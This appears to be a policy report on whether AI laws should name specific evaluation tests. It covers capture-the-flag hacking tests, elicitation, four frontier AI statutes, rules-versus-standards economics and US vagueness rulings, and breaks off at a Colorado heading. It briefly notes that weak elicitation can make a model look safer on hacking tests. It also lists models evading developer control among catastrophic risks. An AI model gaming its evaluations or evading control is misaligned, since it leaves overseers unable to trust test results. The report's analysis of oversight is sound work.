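# Should laws name the tests AI developers must run? Legal certainty, compliance costs and false precision

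## What does it mean for a law to specify an AI evaluation?

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. Developers run evaluations during training and again before release, and governments and outside firms also run some. People use the results as evidence about risk in decisions such as whether to release a model, which safeguards to add and what to tell the public. The European Union (in 2024) and three US states (California and New York in 2025, Illinois in 2026) have enacted laws that require some form of testing or risk assessment from frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. None of the four laws names a particular test.

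Much of the legal interest is in dangerous-capability tests, which measure whether a model could carry out, or help with, something seriously harmful. A common test for hacking uses capture-the-flag, a format from security competitions. The evaluator builds an isolated computer network with a known weakness and hides a short string of text, the flag, on a machine that the weakness exposes. The model gets a description of the target, a command line and a limit on time or steps. It must find the weakness, write code to exploit it and return the flag. Scoring only requires checking whether the string matches. The evaluator repeats this over a few dozen tasks of varying difficulty and reports how many the model solved.

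That number depends on more than the model. Suppose (the figures are invented) that a model has a one in ten chance of solving each of 40 tasks on any attempt. With one attempt per task, it will solve about four. With ten independent attempts per task, it has about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9^10) of solving each task at least once, so it will solve about 26. Evaluators call the work of bringing out a model's full abilities "elicitation". It includes better prompts, software tools, repeated attempts, and further training so that the model stops refusing harmful requests. A developer that puts little effort into elicitation will get a low score, which on a test of hacking ability makes the model look safer.

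A law that required "a capture-the-flag test" would leave much of the test undefined. For two developers to run the test the same way, the law, or a document it refers to, has to specify the tasks, the model version, the tools, the number of attempts, any further training, whether the safeguards are on or off, and the scoring.

### Five levels of specificity

Legal drafters rarely go that far, and they have several stopping places on the way. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, describe a spectrum that runs from principles such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure" to rules that send the developer to a set protocol. Five specimen clauses, with an imaginary Protocol C-1 for hacking tests, mark out the range:

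1. Keep risk acceptable: "A developer shall not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm."
2. Test adequately: "Before release, a developer shall adequately test the model for catastrophic risk."
3. Test for listed dangers: "Before release, a developer shall test whether the model can assist in making a biological weapon, conduct a cyberattack without human supervision, or evade its developer's control."
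4. Follow a named protocol: "Before release, a developer shall test the model under Protocol C-1, version 3, using the tools, attempts and further training set out there."
5. Reach a stated score: "A developer shall not release a model that solves more than 10 of the 40 tasks in Protocol C-1, version 3."

A duty to keep risk acceptable doesn't require testing, though a developer without test results would have little evidence to show a court. The simplest open-ended testing duty is to "test adequately", which lets the developer choose the method, though someone else may later judge that choice. A list of dangers specifies what the developer must look for but not how thoroughly. The law names a specific test only if it prescribes a protocol.

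Requiring a score goes much further than requiring a protocol. A developer whose model solves 26 tasks complies with the protocol clause if it ran the test properly, but the score clause bars it from releasing the model. The protocol clause leaves somebody to decide what to do with the result, while under the score clause the law has made that decision in advance for every model, based on the 40 tasks. A law can also combine the levels by naming a test within a broader duty to keep risk acceptable. In that case, passing the test may or may not be enough to comply.

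The legislature doesn't have to write Protocol C-1 itself. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, from the legal research group Institute for Law & AI, compares definitions in statutes with definitions in agency regulations, and most of the comparison carries over to tests. Statutes are slow to pass, and opponents have many chances to block them. Agencies can issue more detailed rules, revise them faster and draw on more specialised staff. But statutes have more democratic legitimacy and are better protected against challenge in court. Lawmakers can combine the two by putting a broad threshold in the statute and the technical detail in a regulation. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had a similar structure. It described dangerous models in general terms, told the Commerce Department to work out the technical conditions, and set a numerical threshold to use in the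 meantime.

A law can also leave the choice of tests to standards bodies, whose technical standards it can then recognise, or to the developers themselves. US states have mostly left it to the developers.

### What the four laws require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the first of the state laws to take effect, requires a large frontier developer to write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework". The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects. The relevant section of the law does not contain the word "test", and the second subject is the closest to a testing duty: "defining and assessing thresholds used by the large frontier developer" to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. When it releases a new model, the company must also publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators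 took part.

The statute does list dangers in its definition of catastrophic risk, which is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of three things: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime by the model without meaningful human oversight; or a model evading the control of its developer or user. SB 53 therefore sits at the third level on subject matter, but it is looser than the second level on method because the section sets no minimum quality for the assessment. A staff analysis for the California Assembly called the bill's approach "very light-touch".

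Because the law requires developers to "comply with" their frameworks, a developer that writes a test into its framework breaks the law if it skips that test. In effect, each large developer names its own test, and the state enforces that choice.

New York's law now has nearly the same text as California's. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, she complained in a memorandum that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments she signed on March 27, 2026 addressed the complaint by aligning the act with California's law, but they did not add a test. In the amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the framework "describes in detail how the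 large frontier developer handles" the ten subjects, while California's version says only "describes how" and "approaches". It is hard to guess how much weight a court would give to "in detail". New York also gives a new office in its Department of Financial Services the power to make rules. It is unclear whether that power includes prescribing a test, since the bill's examples all concern reporting, publication and the sharing of plans.

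The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) keeps California's wording, requiring a framework that "describes how the large frontier developer approaches" the same subjects. Its main addition is a yearly audit by an independent third party, who reports on the developer's internal controls and on whether the developer has substantially complied with the act. The audit provisions don't require the auditor to rerun the developer's tests or judge whether the developer chose good ones.

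The EU's wording comes closest to naming a test. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" (roughly, the risk of large-scale harm that comes with the most capable models) to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The evaluation must include adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The article does not name the standardised protocols and leaves others to define them. Codes of practice and European technical standards are recognised ways to show compliance.

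All four laws use numbers to decide who has these duties. The main one is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

| Law | Who has the testing or assessment duty | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of models with systemic risk, which the law presumes above 10^25 operations | Duties from August 2, 2025; Commission enforcement from August 2, 2026 |
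| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with annual revenue above $500 million | January 1, 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Same as California | January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | Act from January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 |

In December 2026, therefore, only the EU and California duties are in force. The EU has begun to use its powers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, sent model providers its first formal requests on August 24. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* says the Illinois act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the duty to publish a report with each new model has no later start date. Those reports therefore seem to be required a year before the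 frameworks whose assessments they are meant to summarise.

The revenue threshold in the state laws matters for the argument about small companies. A California developer that trains a model above 10^26 operations but earns less than $500 million still has to publish a short report for each model, with details such as its release date, languages and intended uses, but it doesn't have to write a framework or summarise risk assessments. The EU presumption has no revenue condition.

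### Certainty against false precision

The four laws do set exact figures for these thresholds, and the figures have already prompted a smaller version of the dispute over naming tests in law. According to the Institute for Law & AI, compute thresholds are useful because companies can measure compute, regulators can verify it, and developers can estimate before training whether the law will apply. But the Institute also warns that compute is a proxy for what a model can do, which is itself a proxy for risk, and that rules that rely on a proxy for a proxy tend to drift from their purpose.

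In *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, written for the think tank Center for Data Innovation, Michelle Lopes Maldonado is blunter and finds "no strong technical basis" for the definitions. No model on the market had reached the 10^26 threshold when the Biden administration first used it in 2023. Maldonado cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI that roughly 30 notable models will exceed it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. More efficient training also lets developers build equally capable models below it. The European Commission can amend the EU threshold itself under *Article 51* and is reviewing the figure. California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes, and its first recommendations are due by January 1, 2027 under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*.

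California also considered writing a capability test into law. An early version of SB 1047, the more demanding bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, covered models trained with enough compute to match the performance of a 2024 model trained with 10^26 operations. Performance was to be assessed on "benchmarks commonly used" to measure general performance, but the bill didn't name them. Legislators later replaced this test with a training-cost threshold of $100 million, which is much easier to check but a weaker measure of what a model can do.

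The case for naming tests starts with a company that wants to obey the law. If the law names the test, the company can budget for it, run it before release and know whether it has complied. If the law only requires it to test "adequately", the company has to guess what an official or a judge will later accept, perhaps after something has gone wrong. As the Institute for Law & AI points out about vague definitions, cautious firms respond by doing more than the law requires, while others unintentionally do too little and are punished for it. The public is also worse off, because compliance is weaker and there is more litigation. Guesswork is most expensive, relative to size, for firms without a large legal department. A named test also makes enforcement simpler, because officials can check whether the company ran it and what the result was instead of weighing competing expert opinions. And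 it prevents developers, who have the most to gain from an easy test, from choosing their own.

Hochul's memorandum belongs on this side of the dispute, as a complaint about specificity, though she accepted a different remedy. The California and New York legislatures also come surprisingly close to this position. Both formally found that "mandatory, standardized, and objective" reporting or disclosure is necessary, then passed laws under which each developer sets its own thresholds, so the results may not be very standardised.

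Opponents of named tests can accept nearly all of this and still object. A score of 9 out of 40 records how one version of a model did on 40 tasks, with a certain amount of elicitation, on a certain day, but it looks like a measurement of danger. A law that treats 10 as safe and 11 as unsafe implies knowledge that nobody has, which is what "false precision" means in this report. A developer whose model has legally passed also has less reason to keep looking for dangers, and the public has been told that someone checked. Once the test is law, developers will optimize for it, and models may have changed greatly by the time the legislature replaces it.

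Schuett and colleagues, most of them at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, give the fullest version of this view. They accept that specific rules give developers more certainty and are easier to enforce. But they worry that such rules go out of date and encourage box-ticking, so they would start mostly with principles and move towards rules as knowledge improves. John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, similarly argues in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) that transparency duties are the right start for a technology that "changes faster than prescriptive rules can track". Maldonado's complaint about fixed thresholds supports the same view, but Maldonado wants a federal body to maintain a capability-based definition, and it is hard to see how anyone could apply one without agreed tests.

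Schuett and colleagues list seven assumptions behind their advice and say that a more rule-heavy approach might be better if these fail. They assume, for example, that the risks are poorly understood and changing fast, that frontier developers can cope with legal uncertainty, and that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. The assumption about legal uncertainty looks safe for companies with $500 million in revenue. The one about regulators is harder to rely on, because it presupposes a regulator that actually judges companies' practices, and Schuett and colleagues pair their principles with close oversight by regulators and third parties. The EU has some of that oversight, since the AI Office can run its own evaluations of a model under Article 92 of the AI Act. California imposes a loose duty, and SB 53's testing provisions don't make anyone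 responsible for saying when a developer has chosen a poor test.

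## When is a precise rule cheaper than an open-ended duty?

However a law words a testing duty, someone has to work out what a good test looks like. If the law names the test, officials do that work in advance, once for everybody. If it asks for "adequate" testing, each developer does the work separately, and a regulator or judge does it again in every disputed case. Legal theorists call this a choice between rules and standards. A rule, such as a speed limit, fixes beforehand what people must do, while a standard, such as a duty to drive reasonably, leaves somebody to judge afterwards whether they complied.

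Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, turned that difference in timing into a comparison of costs. Rules cost more to create because drafters have to gather information and settle details in advance, while standards cost more to use because people, and later an adjudicator, have to work out what the law requires. The cost of creating a law arises once, but the cost of interpreting it recurs each time it applies, so the case for a rule grows stronger the more often the law applies. A speed limit governs millions of journeys a day, whereas a testing duty for frontier models governs a few companies a few times a year, so this reasoning seems to favor a standard for testing.

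Kaplow adds that people are more likely to follow a law if they can find out cheaply what it requires before they act. Legal uncertainty therefore affects how firms behave as well as what they pay their lawyers.

He also distinguishes when a law's content is set from how detailed it is. A rule can be crude or elaborate, and so can a judge's reasoning under a standard. The two questions are easy to confuse in the dispute over AI tests. Drafters can answer the complaint that 40 hacking tasks are too crude a measure by writing a more elaborate test, though it will cost more. But if nobody knows today which tasks will matter next year, a more elaborate test only gives drafters more to revise.

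### Clarity, ease of use and fit

Diver's *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules*, published nine years before Kaplow's paper, works through a similar choice using airline pilots. Suppose a regulator wants pilots to retire once the expected cost of their accidents exceeds the cost of training a replacement. It could ban anyone over 60 from flying commercially, which was the American rule at the time. It could ban anyone who poses "an unreasonable risk of an accident". Or it could publish tables that combine factors such as age, flying hours, blood pressure and eyesight, and ban pilots with certain combinations.

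Diver compares these versions on three qualities. A rule is transparent if everyone reads its words the same way, accessible if it takes little effort to apply, and congruent if it produces the outcomes the regulator wanted. The age limit is transparent and accessible, but it grounds many healthy pilots. The ban on unreasonable risk is short and appears to match the regulator's aim, but different people will apply it differently. The tables are objective and may sort pilots well, but they are laborious to use. Adding exceptions to the age limit for robust sixty-year-olds doesn't remove the difficulty, because the regulator then has to define "robust".

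AI testing clauses are fairly similar to the pilot rules. "Test adequately" resembles the ban on unreasonable risk, and a pass mark on a fixed set of tasks resembles the age limit. A protocol that specifies tools, attempts and further training for every type of model is like the set of tables. A company could find such a protocol perfectly clear and still spend a lot of money following it. Schuett and colleagues make the same point about long lists of technical requirements, and conclude that legal certainty does not always favour specific rules.

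Diver warns against judging a rule by its wording alone. He suggests asking a sample of the people it covers to apply it to hypothetical cases. Agreement among them measures transparency, agreement with the rulemaker measures congruence, and the time they take measures accessibility. He thinks these measures would be expensive proxies for the qualities themselves, but a legislature could run a small version of the experiment on a draft testing clause before voting on it.

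Diver would then add up the costs and benefits under four headings: how far people comply, how often the rule catches the wrong cases or misses the right ones, what it costs to write, and what it costs to apply. He expects clear rules where harmful conduct is easy to hide or officials have a large caseload, and flexible or intricate ones where mistakes do serious harm. A developer of frontier AI could probably hide weak testing, which favors clear rules. But releasing a dangerous model could do serious harm, which favors flexible or intricate ones, and the small caseload weakens the case for clear rules. Diver also expects legislatures to prefer vague wording because many members with different values have to agree on it, which may explain the American state laws as well as any theory about AI does.

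Diver also distinguishes prohibitions from licences. Licensing decisions are usually few and large, and they depend on predictions about future conduct, so the drafters of licensing rules should give more weight to congruence and less to transparency. A law that bars the release of any model above a stated score works much like a licence. On Diver's reasoning, a simple numerical test suits such a law less well than one that only requires developers to run the test and report the result.

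### How uncertainty distorts testing

Vague duties can lead businesses to spend either more or less on compliance, though businesses often complain that they spend too much. The usual reference for the effect in both directions is *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (Craswell and Calfee, 1986). *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (Calfee and Craswell, 1985), a working paper from the US Federal Trade Commission, sets out the mathematics.

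In their model, a firm chooses how much risk, x, to impose on others. It gains B(x), and other people bear an expected cost of L(x). Society does best at the level x*, where a little more risk would benefit the firm exactly as much as it harms everyone else: B′(x*) = L′(x*). The firm does not know where a court will draw the line. F(x) is the probability that the line turns out to be stricter than x, in which case the firm pays for all the harm. Its expected payoff is therefore B(x) − F(x)L(x). Starting from x*, a little more risk changes that payoff by

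[1 − F(x*)] L′(x*) − F′(x*) L(x*)

The term [1 − F(x*)] L′(x*) is the extra harm from a little more risk, multiplied by the chance that the firm escapes liability, and it leads the firm to take too little care. The term F′(x*) L(x*) leads the firm to take too much care, because a little more risk also makes it more likely to be liable for all the harm. The firm undercomplies if the first term is larger and overcomplies if the second is larger.

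An invented example applies this to a developer's testing budget, with amounts in millions of dollars. If a court finds the testing inadequate, the developer must pay for all the expected harm. The last two columns show the developer's expected cost, with the chance of liability in brackets.

| Spent on testing | Expected harm to others | Total cost to society | Developer's cost if spending changes the odds a lot | Developer's cost if spending barely changes the odds |
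|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 12 | 11.0 (90%) | 5.0 (30%) |
| 4 | 6 | 10 | 7.0 (50%) | 5.5 (25%) |
| 6 | 5 | 11 | 6.5 (10%) | 7.0 (20%) |
| 8 | 4.5 | 12.5 | 8.0 (0%) | 8.7 (15%) |

Society does best if the developer spends 4 on testing, and a developer that knew 4 was enough would spend exactly that. A developer that is unsure spends 6 if extra spending greatly reduces its odds of a penalty. It spends only 2 if spending barely changes those odds, perhaps because regulators rarely look. So we can't tell from an open-ended duty's vagueness alone whether developers will test too much or too little.

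Larger penalties reduce undercompliance but worsen overcompliance. Calfee and Craswell show that if a firm pays only for the additional harm caused by falling short of the standard, overcompliance disappears and only undercompliance remains. Firms that dislike risk lean further towards overcompliance when they face full damages. Firms can end up at the wrong level of compliance even if courts are equally likely to err on the strict side and on the lenient side.

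A named test removes the guesswork, but drafters have to set it at the right level. In the example, a rule that requires spending of 8 costs society 12.5, more than the 11 that results from overcompliance with the vague duty.

### A break-even condition

A simple inequality collects most of these costs and benefits. Over a year, a named test pays for itself if

N × s + E > C + H

N is the number of firms with the duty, and s is what each saves by not having to guess what the duty requires. E is what the enforcer saves, and C is the cost of writing and revising the test. H is the harm from a poorly fitting test, including dangerous models that pass and safe ones that fail.

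The figures here are illustrative. Suppose each revision costs $3 million and officials revise the test twice a year, so C is $6 million. If the test covers six frontier developers and saves each $400,000, the total saving is $2.4 million, less than half of C. If it instead covers 500 smaller firms and saves each $40,000, the total is $20 million. Leaving E and H aside, the test breaks even at 15 frontier developers or 150 smaller firms.

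Lower enforcement costs add to the gain from naming the test, but not enough to justify it for the frontier developers. If the regulator saves $1 million a year on them, the total gain rises to $3.4 million, which is $2.6 million less than the $6 million needed to break even. If the regulator saves $3 million a year on the 500 smaller firms, the total gain for that group is $23 million, and naming the test is worthwhile unless its poor fit causes more than $17 million of harm a year.

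The frontier result changes if the saving recurs with every model. If six developers each release three models a year and save $400,000 on each, they save $7.2 million in total. The enforcement saving brings this to $8.2 million, so the precise rule is still cheaper if its poor fit causes less than $2.2 million of harm. Kaplow's argument depends on how often the law applies, and the number of models may be a better measure of that than the number of companies.

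Fewer revisions also look tempting. With one revision a year, C falls to $3 million and the six developers' original $3.4 million covers it. But the test is then out of date for longer. Suppose a new test fits perfectly, and its harm then grows steadily until the next revision, at a rate of g million dollars a year for each year of age. With n revisions a year, the test is on average 1/(2n) years old, so the yearly cost in millions is

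3n + g/(2n)

This cost is lowest when n = √(g/6), where it equals √(6g). Two revisions a year therefore minimise the cost only if g is 24. In that case, officials spend $6 million on revisions and the test does another $6 million of harm as it ages between revisions, for a total of $12 million. The 500 smaller firms' $23 million still covers that total, but the frontier developers' $8.2 million no longer does.

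For frontier models, though, the expected harm, H, could easily outweigh everything else. If a named test leads developers to search less widely for risks, and this raises the yearly chance of a $1 billion accident by one percentage point, the expected harm is $10 million a year. An increase of just 0.24 percentage points would cancel the six developers' entire $2.4 million saving.

H can also be negative, because it should be measured against the tests that developers would otherwise choose. Diver describes a trade-off between misspecification, when the rulemaker writes the wrong rule, and misapplication, when people misread a vague one. If a named test catches dangers that developers' own tests miss and reduces the chance of the same accident by 0.3 percentage points, it prevents $3 million of expected harm, which is enough to cover the $2.6 million shortfall. So for the largest developers,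 the economic case depends much less on savings in compliance costs than on whether the named test provides better evidence than their own tests.

The smaller-firm case has a different weakness, because the revenue threshold in the state laws exempts small developers. The $20 million saving would exist only if lawmakers first extended the duty to those 500 firms.

### Why Schuett and colleagues would wait

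Schuett and colleagues make a similar comparison for frontier AI, without quantifying it. Rules require policymakers to know what good conduct is and make them responsible if they get it wrong. Principles shift that work to companies, which are more likely to have the expertise, but it is then harder to tell who is responsible, and regulators may treat similar companies differently. Companies may look for loopholes in a rule, while principles lead them to over- or under-comply depending on how much risk they are willing to take.

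They also argue that rules discourage companies from finding better ways to comply. This objection seems stronger against a rule that prescribes a safety measure than against one that names a test. A developer that has to run the imaginary Protocol C-1 can still make its model safe in any way it likes, though it has less reason to invent a better test.

They recommend choosing the level of detail separately for each requirement in a law. They would first set a limit on how specific the requirement should be, based on how well people understand the risk, whether anyone knows how to reduce it, how much legal certainty matters and how closely companies' interests match the public's. They would then decide who should write the details, based on who has the expertise, who can update the text quickly, whose incentives are sound and who can supervise whom.

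The answers differ across the nine safety practices they examine, which come from a list the British government published in 2023. They think reporting duties can already be quite specific, because governments know roughly what information they want and companies have reasons to withhold it. They recommend abstract wording for AI evaluations for now, in legislation, agency regulations and even voluntary technical standards. At most, a law could list the types of capability to examine, call for independent testers and require that the results inform release decisions.

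Their main reason is the difficulty of elicitation, which means bringing out a model's abilities. They call the testing of frontier models "more art than science" and say that the best elicitation method can differ greatly between models. The developer's own staff usually know most about what works on their model, so a government protocol that fixed the prompts and tools might miss abilities that the developer could have found.

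This is a good argument against fixing the prompts and tools, but a weaker one against fixing the tasks. A law could name 40 tasks and let each developer decide how to get the best performance from its model. But a developer that wants a low score would then control much of what determines it. Schuett and colleagues accept that developers' incentives differ from the public interest, and they rely on close supervision to deal with this. Regulators would have the power to correct bad practices, and some might work permanently in the developers' offices.

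The advice depends on seven assumptions, most of which bear on a term in the break-even condition:

| Assumption (2024) | Effect on the case for a named test |
|---|---|
| People understand the risks poorly, and the risks change fast | More harm from poor fit |
| Many safety practices are still new | More frequent revisions |
| Developers are best placed to improve safety practices | A fixed method holds back better ones |
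| Developers' incentives differ from the public interest | Unclear, since developers could exploit a loose principle or game a precise rule |
| Regulators lack expertise and information | A higher cost of writing the test |
| Regulators can judge company practices better than they can write detailed rules | A smaller saving for the enforcer |
| Frontier developers can handle regulatory uncertainty | Less weight on the saving per firm |

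Assessing a safety practice may not always be much easier than specifying one. Schuett and colleagues say it is "significantly easier", which is plausible when the practice is obviously bad. But a regulator that wants to reject a competent-looking set of hacking tests needs some idea of what a sufficient set would contain, and working that out is much of the work of writing a protocol.

### Can frontier developers handle the uncertainty?

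In brief support of their last assumption, Schuett and colleagues note that in 2024 only a handful of companies, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, were developing frontier systems, and that these companies had millions of customers and market values in the billions. The revenue threshold means the assumption holds in the American states, at least as far as money is concerned, but in the EU a company with a large model and little revenue could have to interpret "state of the art" with a small legal team.

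Firms that can withstand legal uncertainty may still want less of it. Baker and Raskolnikov, in *Harmful Harmless and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, argue that more uncertainty directly hurts a firm by raising the chance that a regulator will disapprove of what it did. The firm can adjust its compliance effort a little, but this recovers very little of the loss. They are therefore unsurprised that large, well-advised companies lobby for clear rules and will even accept less favourable ones to get them. If frontier developers behave this way, lawmakers could ask them to accept a more demanding test in return for a clear one.

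Calfee and Craswell's result is a more serious problem for the assumption. In their basic model, every firm is indifferent to risk and can pay whatever the court orders, yet firms still choose the wrong level of care. So even a developer that could easily survive an open-ended duty may test too little under it.

Under California's law, large developers choose most of their own testing obligations, so they face less uncertainty about testing than Schuett and colleagues had in mind. California's experience is therefore weak evidence of how developers would cope with a demanding principle. The EU's will be more informative because its AI Office can question a developer's methods.

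### Is regulation becoming more rule-based?

Schuett and colleagues expect regulation to become more specific as best practices emerge and regulators gain expertise. The laws enacted since their chapter appeared are not much more specific about testing. Oversight has grown instead, through the Illinois audits, the EU's new enforcement powers and New York's rule-making office. The New York law's examples of possible rules are about disclosure, where Schuett and colleagues thought specific requirements were already feasible.

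So far, state legislation has roughly followed the order they recommended. But Diver's simpler explanation, that legislators find it easier to agree on vague wording, also fits. The prediction is about what happens once testing methods settle and regulators become skilled, so two years of state legislation don't test it.

The break-even condition gives one reason to think they may be right in the long run. At the illustrative saving of $400,000 per model, the total saving on the 30 or so models that Epoch AI projects above the 10^26 threshold by 2027 would be $12 million a year, which equals the cost of the test when g is 24. With 200 models, roughly the projection for 2030, the saving would be $80 million. If the harm from an outdated test grows in proportion to the number of models, g rises to 160, and the lowest yearly cost of the test is √(6 × 160), or about $31 million, with about five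 revisions a year. Savings grow in proportion to the number of models, but the cost grows only with the square root of that number, because one revision serves all the models.

That calculation assumes that officials can write a good replacement every ten weeks and that every model above the threshold has a developer with a testing duty. Either assumption could be wrong. If AI progress makes tests go out of date faster, g rises further and reduces the gain.

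American nuclear regulation moved the other way. According to Schuett and colleagues, it began with specific requirements, which failed to prevent the Three Mile Island accident and which critics also considered too burdensome. From the 1990s, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission moved towards principles. Unlike AI regulators, early nuclear regulators knew more about the technology than the industry did, because it came out of the US military.

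## Would courts strike down an open-ended testing duty as too vague?

An unclear testing duty costs firms money and distorts how much they test. In the United States it can also be unconstitutional, so courts may strike down a duty that a state words too loosely. No court appears to have ruled on whether a duty to test AI models is too vague, but since September 2025 federal judges have ruled on similar wording in laws about social media, children's data and AI training data. Their reasoning suggests that an open-ended testing duty would probably survive, provided the law defines the harms it covers and bases liability on what the developer did rather than on what later happened to a user.

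### The void-for-vagueness doctrine

The US constitutional guarantee of due process includes a rule against vague laws, known as the void-for-vagueness doctrine. Judge Milan Smith (2026) restates its two grounds in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*. A law is void if people of ordinary intelligence have no reasonable opportunity to understand what it prohibits, or if it "authorizes or even encourages arbitrary and discriminatory enforcement". A developer under a duty to "test adequately" could complain on the first ground that it can't tell how much testing is enough, and on the second that an attorney general is free to accept a set of tests from one company and reject the same tests from a company he dislikes.

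How much vagueness courts tolerate depends on the kind of law. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Supreme Court allowed more vagueness in economic regulation, because businesses can read the law in advance and ask officials what it means. It also allowed more where penalties are civil rather than criminal. Courts are stricter when a law affects speech, because people who are unsure what the law prohibits may not say things they are entitled to say. A duty to run tests looks like ordinary economic regulation, but the California, New York and Illinois laws also require developers to publish something about those tests, which compels speech.

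A challenger must also choose between a facial challenge, which asks the court to block a provision for everybody, and an as-applied challenge, which asks for protection only for the challenger, on its own facts. Facial challenges are harder to win. Courts relax the usual requirements somewhat in free-speech cases, but the challenger still has to show the full range of activities the law covers and prove that a substantial number of its applications are unconstitutional relative to the legitimate ones. Smith acknowledges that this may be unrealistic for a law covering much of the internet. It would be far easier for a testing duty that applies to a handful of frontier developers.

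The nearest equivalent in EU law is the principle of legal certainty, which requires rules to be clear and precise so that the people they bind can foresee their effects. The EU's Court of Justice can invalidate legislation that violates the principle, but it accepts general wording that courts and regulators will make more precise over time. A provider challenging the phrase "state of the art" in the AI Act would therefore have to show more than that the phrase is open to interpretation.

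### "High-level summary": X.AI v. Bonta

The closest American ruling on an AI law concerns disclosure. California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI systems to publish a "high-level summary" of the datasets they used. The summary must cover twelve topics, including where the data came from, whether any of it is under copyright and when the developer collected it. xAI, the developer of the Grok models, sued in December 2025 and asked for a preliminary injunction, which would suspend the law during the case. To get one, xAI had to show that it was likely to win.

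In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block California's AI training disclosure law for vagueness. The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, reproduces much of his reasoning in *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment*. Bernal conceded that "high-level summary" might not be clear on its own, but thought the law's list of topics made up for it. xAI objected that the list was not exhaustive, so a developer couldn't know what else to include. Bernal answered that appeals court precedent allows laws with no list of factors, so an incomplete list is probably enough.

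xAI also complained that the law didn't define "dataset". Bernal pointed out that the company had used the word with ease throughout its own complaint, and had not alleged that it was ambiguous by industry standards.

Other objections failed for lack of evidence. The law refers to "training" data in one place and data used in "development" in another, and Bernal said that resolving the difference would require more material on what legislators intended and how the industry uses the terms. xAI also asked whether the duty covers models that a company licenses from someone else. Bernal declined to decide because xAI had brought an as-applied challenge and had not alleged that it had any such models.

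The ruling is preliminary, and Bernal left open whether evidence could change the outcome. It also concerns a fairly easy duty, because a developer already knows what data it bought and when, and only has to write this down. A developer that must test "adequately" has to judge the quality of its tests, and it cannot learn from Bernal's reasoning how good they have to be. The decision is therefore better evidence about duties to describe tests than about duties to run good ones.

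xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reports that xAI asked the court on November 18 to reverse Bernal, and that no decision had appeared by November 28. When the ruling comes, it may not say much about vagueness. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), filed in support of California, deals only with free speech, which seems to be the main dispute.

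### "Materially detrimental": NetChoice v. Bonta

California lost on vagueness in the case that Smith decided on March 12, 2026, which concerned the California Age-Appropriate Design Code Act. Under the act, an online business may not use a child's personal information in a way that it "knows, or has reason to know, is materially detrimental" to the child's health or well-being. For several other uses, the business needs a compelling reason to think that they are in the "best interests of children". The act also bans manipulative interface designs, called "dark patterns", that lead children into materially detrimental actions. Penalties run up to $2,500 per child for a negligent violation and $7,500 for an intentional one.

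NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, had persuaded a trial judge to block the whole act. The Ninth Circuit panel lifted most of that injunction but kept it for these restrictions, because it thought NetChoice was likely to prove them too vague.

California argued that "materially detrimental" has a plain meaning, and gave examples such as using a child's data to connect the child with an abuser or to recommend tobacco. Smith replied that these extreme cases don't show where the line is. Businesses need to know whether lost sleep, distraction and hurt feelings count, and the act gave no guidance on any of them. It also referred to harm to "a child", which made the problem worse because a service with millions of young users could be liable whenever one of them suffered something a regulator considered material.

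The state had a better precedent for "best interests", which family courts apply all the time. Smith answered that a family court considers one child and has a detailed record of that child's circumstances, whereas the act required a business to decide in advance what is best for every child who might use its service. The same phrase can therefore be clear enough in one area of law and too vague in another.

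Finally, California argued that the words "reason to know" protect businesses by making them liable only for harm they had grounds to expect. Smith accepts that such a requirement can reduce vagueness. In an earlier drug case, the question was whether the defendant had reasonable cause to believe that someone would turn pseudoephedrine into an illegal drug, and the answer depended on facts the defendant knew. But under the children's act, a business could know every relevant fact and still not know whether lost sleep counts as a material detriment.

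Another part of the same act bears more directly on testing. It requires businesses to work out how old their young users are, with a "reasonable level of certainty" that depends on the risks, or else give every user the protections meant for children. That is about as open-ended as "test adequately". Yet the trial judge, who found the other restrictions too vague, thought NetChoice was unlikely to win on vagueness against this one. The judge blocked it on free-speech grounds, and the Ninth Circuit lifted that injunction without ruling on whether the wording was clear. The difference may be that age is a fact, so people can agree on what a business is looking for even if they disagree about how hard it should try to find out.

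In September 2025 a different Ninth Circuit panel had rejected a vagueness challenge in another case with the same name, *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2025). According to the court's summary, the challengers called the phrase "addictive feed" pejorative and standardless. But the law applies to services that personalise feeds using information from the user, and a company can check whether its own software does that without working out whether any particular teenager is addicted.

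### "Reasonable care" in Colorado

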